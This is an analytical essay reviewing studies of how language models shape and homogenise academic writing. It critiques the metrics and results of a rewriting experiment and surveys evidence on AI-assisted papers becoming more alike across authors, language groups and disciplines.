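Some writers treat frequency as guidance. In *CorpusStudio*, Dang, Swoopes and colleagues (2025) tested a writing program that shows authors the patterns in 478 papers from two HCI conferences, IUI and UIST. A sidebar lists section titles in their usual order, with the number of papers that use each. When the author presses a key, the program finds 25 sentences from similar places in other papers and colours the words that recur. Its designers reason that the more alike these sentences are, the more rigid the convention is.

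This resembles inferring a strong norm from low variance, and it has a similar weakness. The designers gave descriptions of a study's participants as an example of a fixed pattern, but these descriptions may be alike because there are few ways to report that eight women and eight men took part.

Sixteen people used the program to outline a paper and write part of it. One avoided rare section titles, because a title found in one or two papers "doesn't make me feel confident that it's common". Others kept their own wording when they disliked more common wording, so they distinguished between what is usual and what is good. Two participants found little on their topic and concluded that it might be new to the community. That conclusion was hasty, because the collection covered only two conferences over three years.

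Fourteen of the 16 participants said they understood their venue's expectations better after using the program. But Dang and colleagues found no significant difference between how well participants thought they could identify norms with the program and how well they thought they could by reading past papers. The test was weak because it had so few participants. Only two of them were writing for a conference in the collection, and most were writing for CHI, a larger HCI conference.

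Dang and colleagues assume that their examples meet the community's standards because the papers passed peer review. That assumption is reasonable for a paper as a whole, but reviewers may accept a paper for its experiment even if they dislike its introduction.

Rarity is even harder to interpret. Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues (2026), in *SHARE*, trained language models on texts from the social sciences and humanities, mostly in English. They pair the models with an interface called MIRROR, which marks unlikely words in a user's text instead of writing anything itself. If the model gives a word the probability p, the word's surprisal is −log p. The program compares this with H, the average surprisal to be expected at that point in the text, and divides by the standard deviation σ:

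z = (−log p − H) / σ

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 90% and "positive" 10%. If the author writes "positive", its surprisal is 2.30. The average surprisal, H, is 0.33 and σ is 0.66, so z is 3 and the word stands out. If ten words each had a probability of 10%, each would also have a surprisal of 2.30, but H would be 2.30 too, so none would stand out.

In tests, the program marked the misspelling "platforma" and, with the larger model, a theory credited to the wrong scholars. It also marked "African" and "locations" in an article by Gregory Gondwe, who asked whether a colleague's story was "equally true from African locations of knowledge production". The larger model's top predictions after "African" were a hyphen (16.7%) and "American" (14.7%). Gonçalves and colleagues conclude that communication scholars mostly use "African" in the phrase "African-American".

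The example doesn't establish much. The two continuations add up to only 31%. The training texts also included Wikipedia articles and old books, so the association may not come from communication scholars. The larger model had completed only 15% of its training, and the researchers describe their examples as anecdotal. A simple check would be to replace "African" with "European" or "Asian" and see whether "locations" still stands out, since the phrase is unusual with any continent.

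Their more general point is convincing. They use "expected" to mean what a field treats as normal, whether or not it is correct, and a model trained on a field's past texts will tend to mark the places and scholars that the field has ignored. The same red highlight can therefore indicate a typing error, a new idea or a long-neglected subject. A journal editor would correct "platforma" but might welcome more research from African universities, even if the phrase "African locations" has rarely appeared in the journal.

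## Can language models rewrite a text to fit another community?

Researchers moving a paper to another field might want a language model to do the rewriting. Four of the ten people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed had already tried using language models in their writing, with mixed success. Six liked the idea of a model that comments on a draft as a reviewer from a particular community would. One, who said "I tend to write to think", wanted no help with the prose itself.

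Bhatt and colleagues had five models rewrite introductions for other communities, because a model that doesn't know what a community expects would be a poor writer or reviewer for it. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral's Ministral 8B, all released in 2023 or 2024. Bhatt and colleagues ran the two OpenAI models between January and March 2025. They didn't give any of the models examples of the target community's papers.

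### 550,000 rewrites

The researchers used each of the 11 computing communities in turn as the target. For each target, they drew 100 introductions at random from each of the other ten communities. They also took the 100 from each whose vocabulary was already most typical of the target, because these are more realistic candidates for a move. This gave 2,000 introductions per target and 22,000 altogether. Five models each wrote five versions of every introduction, for a total of 550,000 rewrites.

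To score the rewrites, the researchers compared the target community's average on each metric with the average of the other ten communities. If the target's average is higher, the metric should go up, and if it is lower, the metric should go down. A change is therefore right if these two differences have the same sign:

- average after rewriting − average before rewriting
- target community's average − other communities' average

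For example, introductions in economics and computation average 1,107 words, compared with 617 elsewhere, so a model adapting a paper for that community should lengthen the introduction.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B look faulty. The tables show it adding about 970 to 1,240 words, although the paper's text describes the models' outputs as always shorter than the originals. The average reading ease of its rewrites and their mentions of tables and figures also fall to exactly 0 for all 11 targets. A processing error is the most likely explanation. The other four models have usable results.

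These four models did well on vocabulary. When they rewrote randomly chosen introductions, the specificity score for the target community rose in 43 of 44 cases. The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo writing for economics and computation, where the score hardly changed.

On most other metrics, the models made the same changes whatever the target. They shortened the introductions, lowered their reading ease and removed mentions of tables and figures. GPT-3.5 also moved statements of a paper's aims towards the end for both speech, where they tend to come late, and NLP, where they come early. The framing metric barely changed. For the three communities with reported figures, the values in the rewrites became more similar to the target's by at most 0.03. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models adapt the words and homogenise everything else, so introductions for different communities become more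 alike.

The table shows average lengths, in words, for the randomly chosen introductions.

| Target | Right direction | Before | Target's own papers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | Llama 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and computation | Longer | 619 | 1,107 | 320 | 534 | 433 | 515 |
| AI | Longer | 656 | 663 | 301 | 566 | 509 | 529 |
| NLP | Shorter | 650 | 531 | 330 | 554 | 535 | 558 |
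| Education | Shorter | 688 | 423 | 325 | 562 | 550 | 560 |

For each of the 11 target communities, GPT-3.5's rewrites averaged between 288 and 330 words, while the communities' own texts averaged between 423 and 1,107. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 did not adjust the length of its rewrites to the target community.

### Right direction, wrong distance

The scoring ignores the size of a change. The introductions that the models adapted for AI averaged 656 words before rewriting, and introductions in AI papers average 663, so matching that average would have meant adding seven words. GPT-3.5 removed about 355, Llama 8B 147, Ministral 127 and GPT-4o mini 90. All four models get the same mark, and a model that removed one word would get it too.

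A model can also change a text's length in the right direction but leave it further from the target community's average. GPT-3.5 gets credit for shortening introductions for NLP, but it took them from 119 words above the NLP average to 201 words below it. Llama 8B finished within four words of that average, but this is less impressive because it cut almost as much for computer vision, where introductions should have become slightly longer.

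The right direction sometimes depends on a tiny difference. Introductions on web and recommendation systems average 616 words and those elsewhere average 622, so shortening a text by any amount counts as a success for that target. A program that deleted the last sentence of every introduction would change length in the right direction for six of the 11 targets, and one that replaced short words with long ones would do the same for reading ease for eight.

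For the vocabulary-matched introductions, the scoring can even reward a move away from the target. The introductions adapted for HCI averaged 475 words before they were adapted, and the HCI average is 605, so they should have been lengthened. But the scoring counts shortening as correct because HCI papers are slightly shorter than papers in other communities. GPT-3.5 cut the introductions to about 250 words and was scored as correct.

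It would be better to measure a text's distance from the target community's average before and after rewriting. A model would then succeed by reducing that distance, and would not be penalized for leaving a suitable text alone.

The tables also contain some errors. The main table lists an average of 648 words for NLP introductions and 531 for the others, but NLP introductions are described in the text as shorter than average. The main table must have the figures swapped, because the appendix of the published version lists them the other way round, which matches the text. The marks are unaffected, since shortening is still counted as correct for NLP in the main table. The changes in reading ease for vocabulary-matched introductions are also identical to two decimal places for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, for all 11 targets. Two models could hardly produce that by chance, so one set is probably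 a copy of the other.

### Did the models learn the vocabulary?

The evidence on vocabulary also looks weaker when judged by how close the rewrites come to the target community's papers. When GPT-3.5 adapted random introductions for education, their average specificity score rose from −0.040 to −0.009, just over a third of the way to the education papers' average of 0.045. Everyday words score around 0, so the model could have raised the score this much just by replacing technical terms with everyday words. Bhatt and colleagues allow for this, saying that the models removed the source community's jargon, introduced the target's, or did both.

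The vocabulary-matched introductions are a better test because most of them already score above 0, and adding everyday words would lower their scores. GPT-3.5 raised the score of those for HCI from 0.017 to 0.032, the average for HCI papers, so it must have added words typical of HCI. But for AI, all four models lowered the score slightly. This is only weak evidence of failure, because the researchers had picked these introductions for their unusually high scores, and almost any rewriting would tend to lower such scores.

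For web and recommendation systems, the matched introductions scored 0.016 before rewriting, already above the 0.012 average for the community's own papers. All four models raised the score further, and GPT-3.5 raised it to twice the community's average. These increases count as correct under the scoring, but a reader from the community might find such an introduction overdone.

### Tasks that a model should refuse

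The scoring rewards some changes that the models could make only by making things up. Most computer vision introductions mention a figure, but a model given only the text of an introduction has no figure to mention. A model also can't turn 619 words into 1,107 without new material, and it didn't have the rest of the paper. A human author who adapts an introduction knows the whole project. It would be fairer to give the model the full paper, or at least to leave out the metrics it can satisfy only by making things up.

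None of the metrics measures whether the rewriting preserved the findings. This matters because the share of sentences with quantitative evidence rose with every usable model. In the introductions that Llama 8B adapted for machine learning, it rose from about 1% to about 4.5%, while the number of sentences fell by a third. That works out to one such sentence for every three introductions before the rewriting and nearly one per introduction afterwards.

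Llama may have invented some of those numbers, or the LLM judge may have detected more numbers in the rewrites because their prose was cleaner. The originals came from automatically extracted text, and the judge had instructions to answer "no" to garbled sentences. Comparing the numbers in a few hundred rewrites with those in the originals could settle this.

### The missing plain rewrite

Bhatt and colleagues don't report what the models do when asked simply to rewrite an introduction, with no community in view. Suppose a plain request makes GPT-3.5 cut 350 words. Then a cut of 300 for economics and computation would mean that the model had adapted the length a little in the right direction, although the text still became much shorter. The effect of naming a community is the difference between the two kinds of request:

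effect of the target = change when adapting for the target − change in a plain rewrite

Comparing targets with one another partly avoids this problem, since a general tendency to shorten should affect them all. GPT-4o mini cut randomly chosen introductions by 14 to 15% for the five communities whose papers are longer than average, and by 15 to 19% for the six whose papers are shorter, so it may have adjusted somewhat to the target. Any adjustment was small compared with the change needed, since introductions would have to grow by 79% to match economics and computation and shrink by 39% to match education. Llama 8B shows no sign of adjusting to the target. It cut 30% for economics and computation, which has the longest introductions, and only 11% for speech, which has some of the shortest.

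Miletić and Falk (2026) later made something close to the missing comparison for style in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*. They took 3,000 passages from NLP papers published in 2022, mostly from the introductions. They collected ten requests that colleagues and students use to improve their writing, such as "Please polish the following text", and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo each passage with one of these requests. The model's versions had longer and more complex words and a less varied vocabulary. The model also often removed references.

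Much of the drop in reading ease that Bhatt and colleagues found probably comes from this same habit of choosing longer words, such as "utilize" for "use", whenever the model polishes a text, whatever the community. When GPT-3.5 adapted introductions for AI, reading ease fell by 19.5 points. Sentences grew from about 21.7 words to 23.5, which explains only two of those points by Flesch's formula. The rest must come from longer words, which added roughly 21 syllables per 100 words.

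A drop in a text's reading-ease score does not necessarily mean that the target community would like it less. Miletić and Falk had 20 NLP researchers compare originals with the model's versions, and on average the researchers found the model's versions slightly clearer. This is not very surprising, since many of the requests had asked for clarity or readability.

Newer models have similar habits. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. Each student revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same essays and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with requests ranging from a general revision to grammar corrections only.

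They then used a program that represents each text as a point, with texts of similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models moved the essays further, and mostly in the same direction, even when asked for minimal edits. In those edits, the models used 31 to 56% fewer pronouns and 40 to 87% more adjectives. The students and the models worked from the same comments, so the comments alone can't explain why the models' revisions mostly moved in the same direction.

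Some edits changed students' arguments. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. An error like this in a research paper would be far more serious than an introduction of the wrong length.

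These are student essays on a single topic, but they show that models can shift texts in a common direction even when not asked to write for a different community. So Bhatt and colleagues are probably right that the models homogenise writing, but much of the effect may come from how models edit in general, which makes it weaker evidence of what they know about NLP or education.

The 2025 test also has no human comparison. Bhatt and colleagues could have scored the interviewees' own pairs of introductions with the same metrics. Ten pairs are too few for firm conclusions, but they would have given some idea of how far a competent author moves a text toward another community's writing. If experienced authors closed only a fifth of the gap in vocabulary, for example, a model that closed a third of it would be doing rather well.

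### Giving newer models a rubric

The 2025 scores come from older models that received only a short request. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* by Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as editors of 90 computer science abstracts. Researchers wrote half of the abstracts, and a model wrote the other half for the same papers.

The two models edited each abstract once with general instructions and once with a rubric listing the criteria for a good abstract. With general instructions, they made the abstracts more economical and placed context and claims better. With the rubric, they made the abstracts even more economical, clarified who was doing what, and simplified sentence structure. They did not significantly improve coherence, meaning how well the text introduces new information and connects its topics.

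This suggests that models respond to criteria when they are explicit. The 12 norms from the interviews could form the basis of such a rubric, with a line for each target community on where the contribution belongs or how early to quote. However, Da Silva and colleagues used automatic measures to score the abstracts on the same properties that the rubric listed. The models may have learned to satisfy the measures without writing abstracts that readers would prefer.

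Weak abstracts gained most. The researchers split the abstracts into a lower and an upper half on each measure, and editing raised the lower half from about the 27th percentile to the 47th on average. The upper half gained a little economy but lost about 14 points on coherence. Any editing would probably produce part of this pattern, since texts with extreme scores tend to move towards the middle when edited. But the upper half did not fall significantly on most measures, so the models seem to have made some real improvements to weak abstracts.

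The models also changed more than they should have. Da Silva and colleagues picked 200 places where a human editor had made a change, often to a single phrase, and asked the models to improve the same passage. The models often rewrote whole sentences. They changed less when the instructions stated how much to change, but still more than the human editors had. An author who wants help adapting one paragraph for new readers would also have to check the sentences around it.

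The human editors in this study did little better. They made about 300 keystroke-level edits per abstract but left the differences between human and AI abstracts largely unchanged. A person who revises a model's draft therefore may not restore the variation the model removed.

Da Silva and colleagues kept each abstract in its own field, so they didn't test whether GPT-5.4 could turn an NLP introduction into one for education researchers. But their results make it unsafe to assume that newer models still fail as GPT-3.5 did.

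### Swapping cricket for baseball

A study of fiction had a result similar to the finding that models change words more readily than structure. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had five models write stories on 125 topics, such as honesty, for children of 193 nationalities. Four of the models were also used in the test on introductions, and Google's Gemma 3 replaced Ministral.

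The researchers trained a classifier to identify the nationality from the story. On GPT-4o mini's stories, it achieved an almost perfect F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.005 for random guessing. They then hid the words most strongly associated with each nationality, including names, places and sports. With 11% of the vocabulary hidden, the classifier performed no better than chance. For the other models' stories, this took between 9 and 17%. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words lowered its performance less.

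The remaining text was also more similar across nationalities. Stories for 58 nationalities had a child who loved to play a sport, such as baseball for an American child and cricket for an Indian one. Bhatt and colleagues infer that the models fill in a common template with local details.

"Template" may be too strong a word, because most of the wording in GPT-4o mini's stories still differed between nationalities when the researchers hid the local words. The overlap in four-word sequences rose from 1.6% to 2.1%. The study also has no stories by human authors. A classifier might well struggle to tell stories by Indian and American writers apart too if someone removed the names, foods and cities.

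The method would still improve the test on introductions, because it doesn't depend on choosing the right metrics. Researchers could hide the target community's jargon in each rewrite, hide each community's jargon in the 81,178 published introductions, and see whether a classifier can still identify the community. If it recognised education papers without their jargon but not the rewrites for education, the models would be missing something that education researchers do in their writing.

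### Examples and fine-tuning

Bhatt and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that receive no examples. Two possible remedies are to put several of the target community's introductions in the prompt and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen texts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared these two methods in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, but they studied literary style.

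In one study, 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. For each author, they received 20 excerpts, a description of the style, and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same material. The writers then judged pairs of passages without knowing which came from a model, and never judged their own. They preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, so even 20 examples and a description were not enough for these models to match the human writers.

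In the second part of the experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. They then trained the model to turn each description back into the author's own text. They left the passage it would later have to imitate out of the training data. The expert judges now preferred the model's version in 62% of cases.

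Besides the training, the two parts differed in scale, with three models and 50 authors in the first and one model and 30 authors in the second. Those differences probably don't explain a rise as large as the one from 17% to 62%. Fine-tuning is also more demanding, since it used on average 583 times as much text as the prompts did. The result depends heavily on who judges, because a separate group of 131 readers without literary training preferred the models' writing in both parts.

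This finding suggests that the 2025 scores don't show the limit of what models can do. GPT-4o was already available then, and with enough of the right text it learned to write in ways that experts liked. The same procedure might work for a research community. Bhatt and colleagues collected about 18,000 NLP introductions. Someone could have one model describe the content of each in neutral terms, then train another to turn the descriptions back into introductions.

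A community is a less definite target than a novelist, though, because its members disagree about good writing. A model trained on all their writing would probably learn their most common habits, including ones that authors follow only to please reviewers.

The literary models' task was also easier in one respect, because the instructions specified what each passage should contain. An author who moves a paper to another field has to choose the content again, for instance by giving the village more prominence than the tagger in the paper on emigrant letters. Fine-tuning could teach a model that literary introductions often open with a single letter. Without a real letter from the archive, the model might then be more likely to invent a person such as Anna Lund.

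## Is AI-assisted writing making published research more alike?

Rewriting tests measure how a model changes a whole text when nobody intervenes. An author using the same model might ask it to fix one paragraph, then keep two of its sentences and rewrite the third. Published papers include only the model's text that authors kept, so they could be much less uniform than the 550,000 rewrites that Bhatt and colleagues collected.

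Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, had models rewrite research abstracts in full, so they call the effect an upper bound. Many people let a model do less. In a trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 55 people could use GPT-4o mini as they liked while writing an essay. About half let it write less than 40% of the text, and 12 refused to have it write any. In the long run, though, the bound may be too low, because researchers who read model prose every day could pick up its habits in sentences they write themselves. A rewriting test would not detect this.

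### Three kinds of convergence

People who say that research writing is becoming more alike may have any of these in mind:

- Individuals: two papers by different authors resemble each other more than they used to.
- National or first-language groups: papers by, say, Japanese and French authors have become harder to tell apart.
- Disciplines: papers in NLP and education have become harder to tell apart.

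One kind of convergence can happen without the others. If, for example, Japanese NLP researchers used "a" and "the" 60 times per 1,000 words on average and French ones 100 times, and both groups moved to 80, the language groups would have converged even if the authors within each group differed from one another as much as before. And if all NLP authors wrote exactly alike, their papers could still differ from education papers as much as ever. A writing norm belongs to a research community, so convergence between disciplines matters most for the norms in the interviews. It is also the kind researchers have studied least.

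### How common is AI help?

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, inferred the use of language models from changes in vocabulary. They tracked 379 words in 1,194,287 open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. The words, such as "these", "potential" and "delves", suit any subject and had become unusually common in abstracts by 2024. For each word, they fitted a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extended the line to predict how often the word would have appeared without language models.

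The line predicted that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would contain "these", but 50% did. Even if a model added the word to every abstract it touched, authors would need to have used one for at least a quarter of the abstracts:

minimum share = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25

No single word appears in every AI-assisted paper, so the researchers repeated the calculation for papers containing at least one word from a larger set. They estimate that authors used a language model in 19% of papers in 2023, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025.

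One edited paragraph may be enough to put a paper among the 89%. In passages of 255 words, the December estimate was 68% for discussion sections but only 32% for methods sections. The calculation also assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend. If researchers have picked up "potential" from reading one another's assisted papers, the estimate is too high. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is small, and they cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing in mid-2025. The two figures for 2025 are close enough to make the estimate believable. But widespread use doesn't by itself make papers alike, since authors may ask the models for different things.

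### Are individual papers more alike?

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analyses the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 proceedings of the HCI conference CHI between 1982 and 2026. Kosch and colleagues inferred AI use mainly from dates. CHI 2024 was the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT, because they submitted their papers in September 2023. The table compares the 2024 to 2026 conferences with those from 2021 to 2023. The variety score is roughly the number of words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive.

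| Measure | 2021–2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters per word | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Reading ease | 29.4 | 22.3 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 91.4 | 108.6 |
| Self-mentions per 10,000 words | 176.6 | 152.8 |
| Hedges per 10,000 words | 95.9 | 97.8 |
| Variation in sentence length | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The first four measures changed more than they had between any earlier pair of three-year periods. Hedging and sentence rhythm hardly moved.

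Kosch and colleagues conclude that CHI prose did not homogenise, mainly on the grounds that its vocabulary became more varied. But the variety score measures the words within one paper, not the differences between papers. If ten authors each wrote "use" throughout, and a model changed some of these to "employ", "leverage" and "utilize" in all ten papers, each paper would become more varied but the ten would be no less alike.

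They also used a more direct measure, the share of four-word sequences that occurred in at least two papers. They drew 25 papers from each year and compared the first 2,000 words of each. Over 60 such draws, the average share was between 0.37% and 0.41% in the decade or so before 2021. It was slightly higher in every year from 2021 to 2025, at 0.42% to 0.45%, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began before ChatGPT existed and disappeared when AI use was probably at its highest, so it is poor evidence that models made the papers more alike. The measure is also narrow, because introductions can follow the same plan without sharing any phrases.

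The date of the change is open to dispute too. Kosch and colleagues place the start of the shift towards longer words at CHI 2021, whose authors submitted their papers in September 2020. They infer that language models accelerated a change that was already under way. The yearly figures fit this account, with reading ease falling by 4 points between 2020 and 2023 and by almost 10 between 2023 and 2026.

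Other things changed at CHI in the same years. The conference replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, and it grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in many new authors. More papers were about AI. To test whether new topics explain the shift, the researchers trained a classifier on function words only, such as "of" and "across". Given one paper from before 2024 and one from after, it would identify the later one 86% of the time, compared with 58% for an earlier period divided at 2014. So the style changed as well as the subjects, but the test can't separate the effect of AI tools from that of the new authors. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) covers more than 600,000 preprint abstracts from computer science, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. The pace and direction of change in those abstracts also shifted after 2022,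 but the study's design can't establish the cause either.

The trial by Abdulhai and colleagues comes closer to identifying a cause. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to the model. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. This is a convergence of opinions more than of style, and it may partly reflect who became a heavy user. Participants decided how much to use the model, and someone with no strong view might well leave more of the essay to it.

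### Are language groups more alike?

Utami and Sasano trained two models to predict an author's native language from a paper's title and abstract. They used eight language groups, counting American and British English separately. They trained the models on 1,600 abstracts of computer science papers and tested them on 1,200 abstracts of NLP papers from three periods. If the predictions are less accurate for later periods, the traces of authors' first languages have presumably faded.

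| Period | First model correct | Second model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016–2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The larger drop came before ChatGPT, around 2016, when Google introduced a much more fluent translation system. The later drop isn't statistically significant, but with only 400 abstracts per period, the difference between two periods has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points. The data therefore can't rule out a second drop as large as the first.

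The researchers inferred tool use from publication dates alone, and native languages from authors' names and institutions. Changes in topic could also explain some of the decline. A title about Japanese word segmentation is a strong clue to its authors' native language however they write, and such titles may have become less common. The traces also haven't faded for every group. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the first model's score for Japanese authors fell from 0.76 to 0.46, while its score for Chinese authors stayed at about 0.87. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers use Chinese language models, which may edit differently, but they have no evidence about which tools the authors used.

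It is also unclear whether all authors are moving towards native English. French, German and Italian authors used to write "a" and "the" more often than East Asian authors did, but in the latest period their rates dropped towards East Asian authors' earlier level.

Holzwarth and colleagues also report convergence between countries. They estimate that authors used a language model in 37% of the 2025 papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of those from elsewhere. The words on their list used to be much rarer in papers from elsewhere, but by 2025 the two groups were nearly level. Their measure exaggerates this convergence because it counts a paper with one listed word the same as a paper with 30, and neither group's share can exceed 100%. For example, if 80% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 60% of the others had contained a listed word anyway, the estimated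 AI use would raise those shares to 87% and 89%.

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some participants in each group, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept, ignore or change them.

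Participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, but accepted suggestions made up about half of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. Individuals' essays became more similar within each country and also across the two countries, where average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Suggestions moved Indians' essays toward those of unassisted Americans more than they moved Americans' essays toward those of unassisted Indians. Writing about Diwali, an Indian participant without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one with suggestions wrote of "happiness and warmth". The Indians' essays became more alike even though the vocabulary in them became more varied, reaching the American level.

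The emails are the best evidence that style changed as well as subject matter, because their topics weren't specific to any country. A classifier identified the writer's country from 83% of the unassisted emails but only 60% of the assisted ones. Guessing "India" every time would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails.

The experiment establishes that people can choose among a model's suggestions and still write more alike. The statistical tests overstate the certainty of this result because they treat 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote the essays. Research writing may also differ, because these participants earned two dollars for four short texts and had little reason to work hard on their wording, whereas researchers may spend months on a paper with their names on it.

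### Are disciplines more alike?

There is almost no evidence on whether AI-assisted writing is making published research more alike. Bhatt and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to suspect that it is, because the models made introductions for different communities more alike. But none of the observational studies measures whether writing in different disciplines has become more similar since researchers began using these models.

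Some studies report changes by field. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) covers abstracts from 2014 to 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, authors in all three disciplines studied used fewer connectives, such as "however". An equal drop in each field would leave the gaps between them unchanged. Changes in how positive and how objective abstracts sounded stood out in computer science, which could move it towards other fields or away from them. *Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) reports that papers in the journal *PLOS ONE* stayed about the same length from 2019 to 2022 and then grew longer, by amounts that depended on the field. Such uneven growth can also separate fields.

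National differences make the question harder to answer. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) finds that, before language models existed, an average of about 20% of the variation in the wording they favour was between fields and 80% was between countries within the same field. If Chinese authors write a larger share of the papers in computing than in history, and change their style most, writing in computing could seem to become more like writing in history only because Chinese and British authors are becoming more alike.

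A proper test would compare papers published before and after 2022 in several fields, by authors from the same countries. Researchers could reasonably start with the metrics of Bhatt and colleagues, applying them to each year separately and checking whether the fields' averages move closer together relative to the spread within each field. The test should include the humanities, where interviewees reported some of the largest differences and where authors may use language models less.

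### Who gains from writing alike?

Researchers who write in a second language have the most obvious reason to want AI help. In 2025, an estimated 85% of biomedical papers from South Korea were written with it, compared with 28% of those from the United Kingdom. Lin and Zhu, in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025), argue that more standardised writing could make publishing more accessible by improving the prose of less experienced researchers. Losing a national style seems a minor drawback if a reviewer would otherwise dismiss a sound experiment because the text is missing articles such as "the".

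Reviewers seem to treat such authors worse. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, analysed 76,453 reviews of papers submitted to the 2018 to 2024 meetings of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Papers with more authors at institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken got lower scores, less praise for clarity and more criticism of it, even after adjusting for what reviewers wrote about novelty, accuracy and other qualities. The analysis has no separate measure of how clear the papers were, so some of the criticism may have been deserved. An author's institution is also a rough guide to first language, since a Chinese researcher at Stanford is counted under the United States.

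The gap narrowed a little after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but for most groups the change wasn't statistically significant. The exception was authors in China, whose papers no longer got lower scores than average. We can't tell how much ChatGPT helped, because the researchers don't know which authors used it, and some reviewers may have begun using it too.

Lepp and Smith also interviewed 13 researchers whose first language isn't English, and one senior organiser. Several said that, as reviewers, they used to take grammatical errors as a sign of a non-native author, and sometimes of weaker science. They now took flowery prose and words like "delve" the same way. One said that a paper in "GPT-style" left a negative impression, and that non-native speakers tend to use the tool more. Another reviewer admitted distrusting both papers with grammatical errors and papers that sounded AI-written,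 and summed up the position of non-native authors: "Damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" Authors who knew about this edited phrasing typical of the model out of their drafts, so they still had extra work.

Interviews with fourteen volunteers can't show how many reviewers think this way, but they suggest a plausible reason why the gap narrowed so little. The tool may also have replaced better help. One interviewee, whose sentences senior students and a supervisor used to rework, said they now give general advice and leave the wording to the interviewee.

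What people take for AI writing depends on what they expect. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 students in Vermont and collected 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had marked an article as AI-generated. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional prose, while the editors, who are supposed to write neutrally, associated it with enthusiasm and promotion. Three editors placed 70% of the marks, so the result may not reflect Wikipedia as a whole. But if research communities differ in the same way, an AI-polished passage could annoy reviewers in one field and go unnoticed in another.

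### Norms as a moving target

Norms estimated from a community's recent papers probably include some habits of language models. The average reading ease of CHI papers fell from 32.3 in 2020 to 18.6 in 2026, so a rewritten introduction that scores 20 would look much too difficult by the 2020 average but about right by the 2026 one. A model that makes every text harder to read could therefore seem to have learned the community's style, when authors had partly taken that style from models.

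Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, describe this process mathematically. In one version, each author settles on a mixture of their own preferred style and the model's, where λ is the pressure to conform:

published style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

For example, suppose one author prefers to put 10% of sentences in the passive voice and another prefers 30%, while the model uses 50%. With λ at 0.5, their papers end up at 30% and 40%. The gap between them has halved, and the norm measured from their papers would be 35%, which is more than either author prefers.

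If developers keep retraining the model on what these two authors publish, giving both equal weight, it gradually moves to 20%, the average of their preferences. The authors then settle at 15% and 25%. The gap is still 10 points, so in this version retraining moves the norm without making the authors more alike. They become identical only if λ reaches 1. Thejaswi and colleagues tested their equations only on simulated authors, and nobody knows what λ is for researchers. They also point out that some convergence is useful, because shared conventions make papers easier to read. But authors may conform more than is good for the group, since each benefits from fluent prose and doesn't bear the loss of variety to others.

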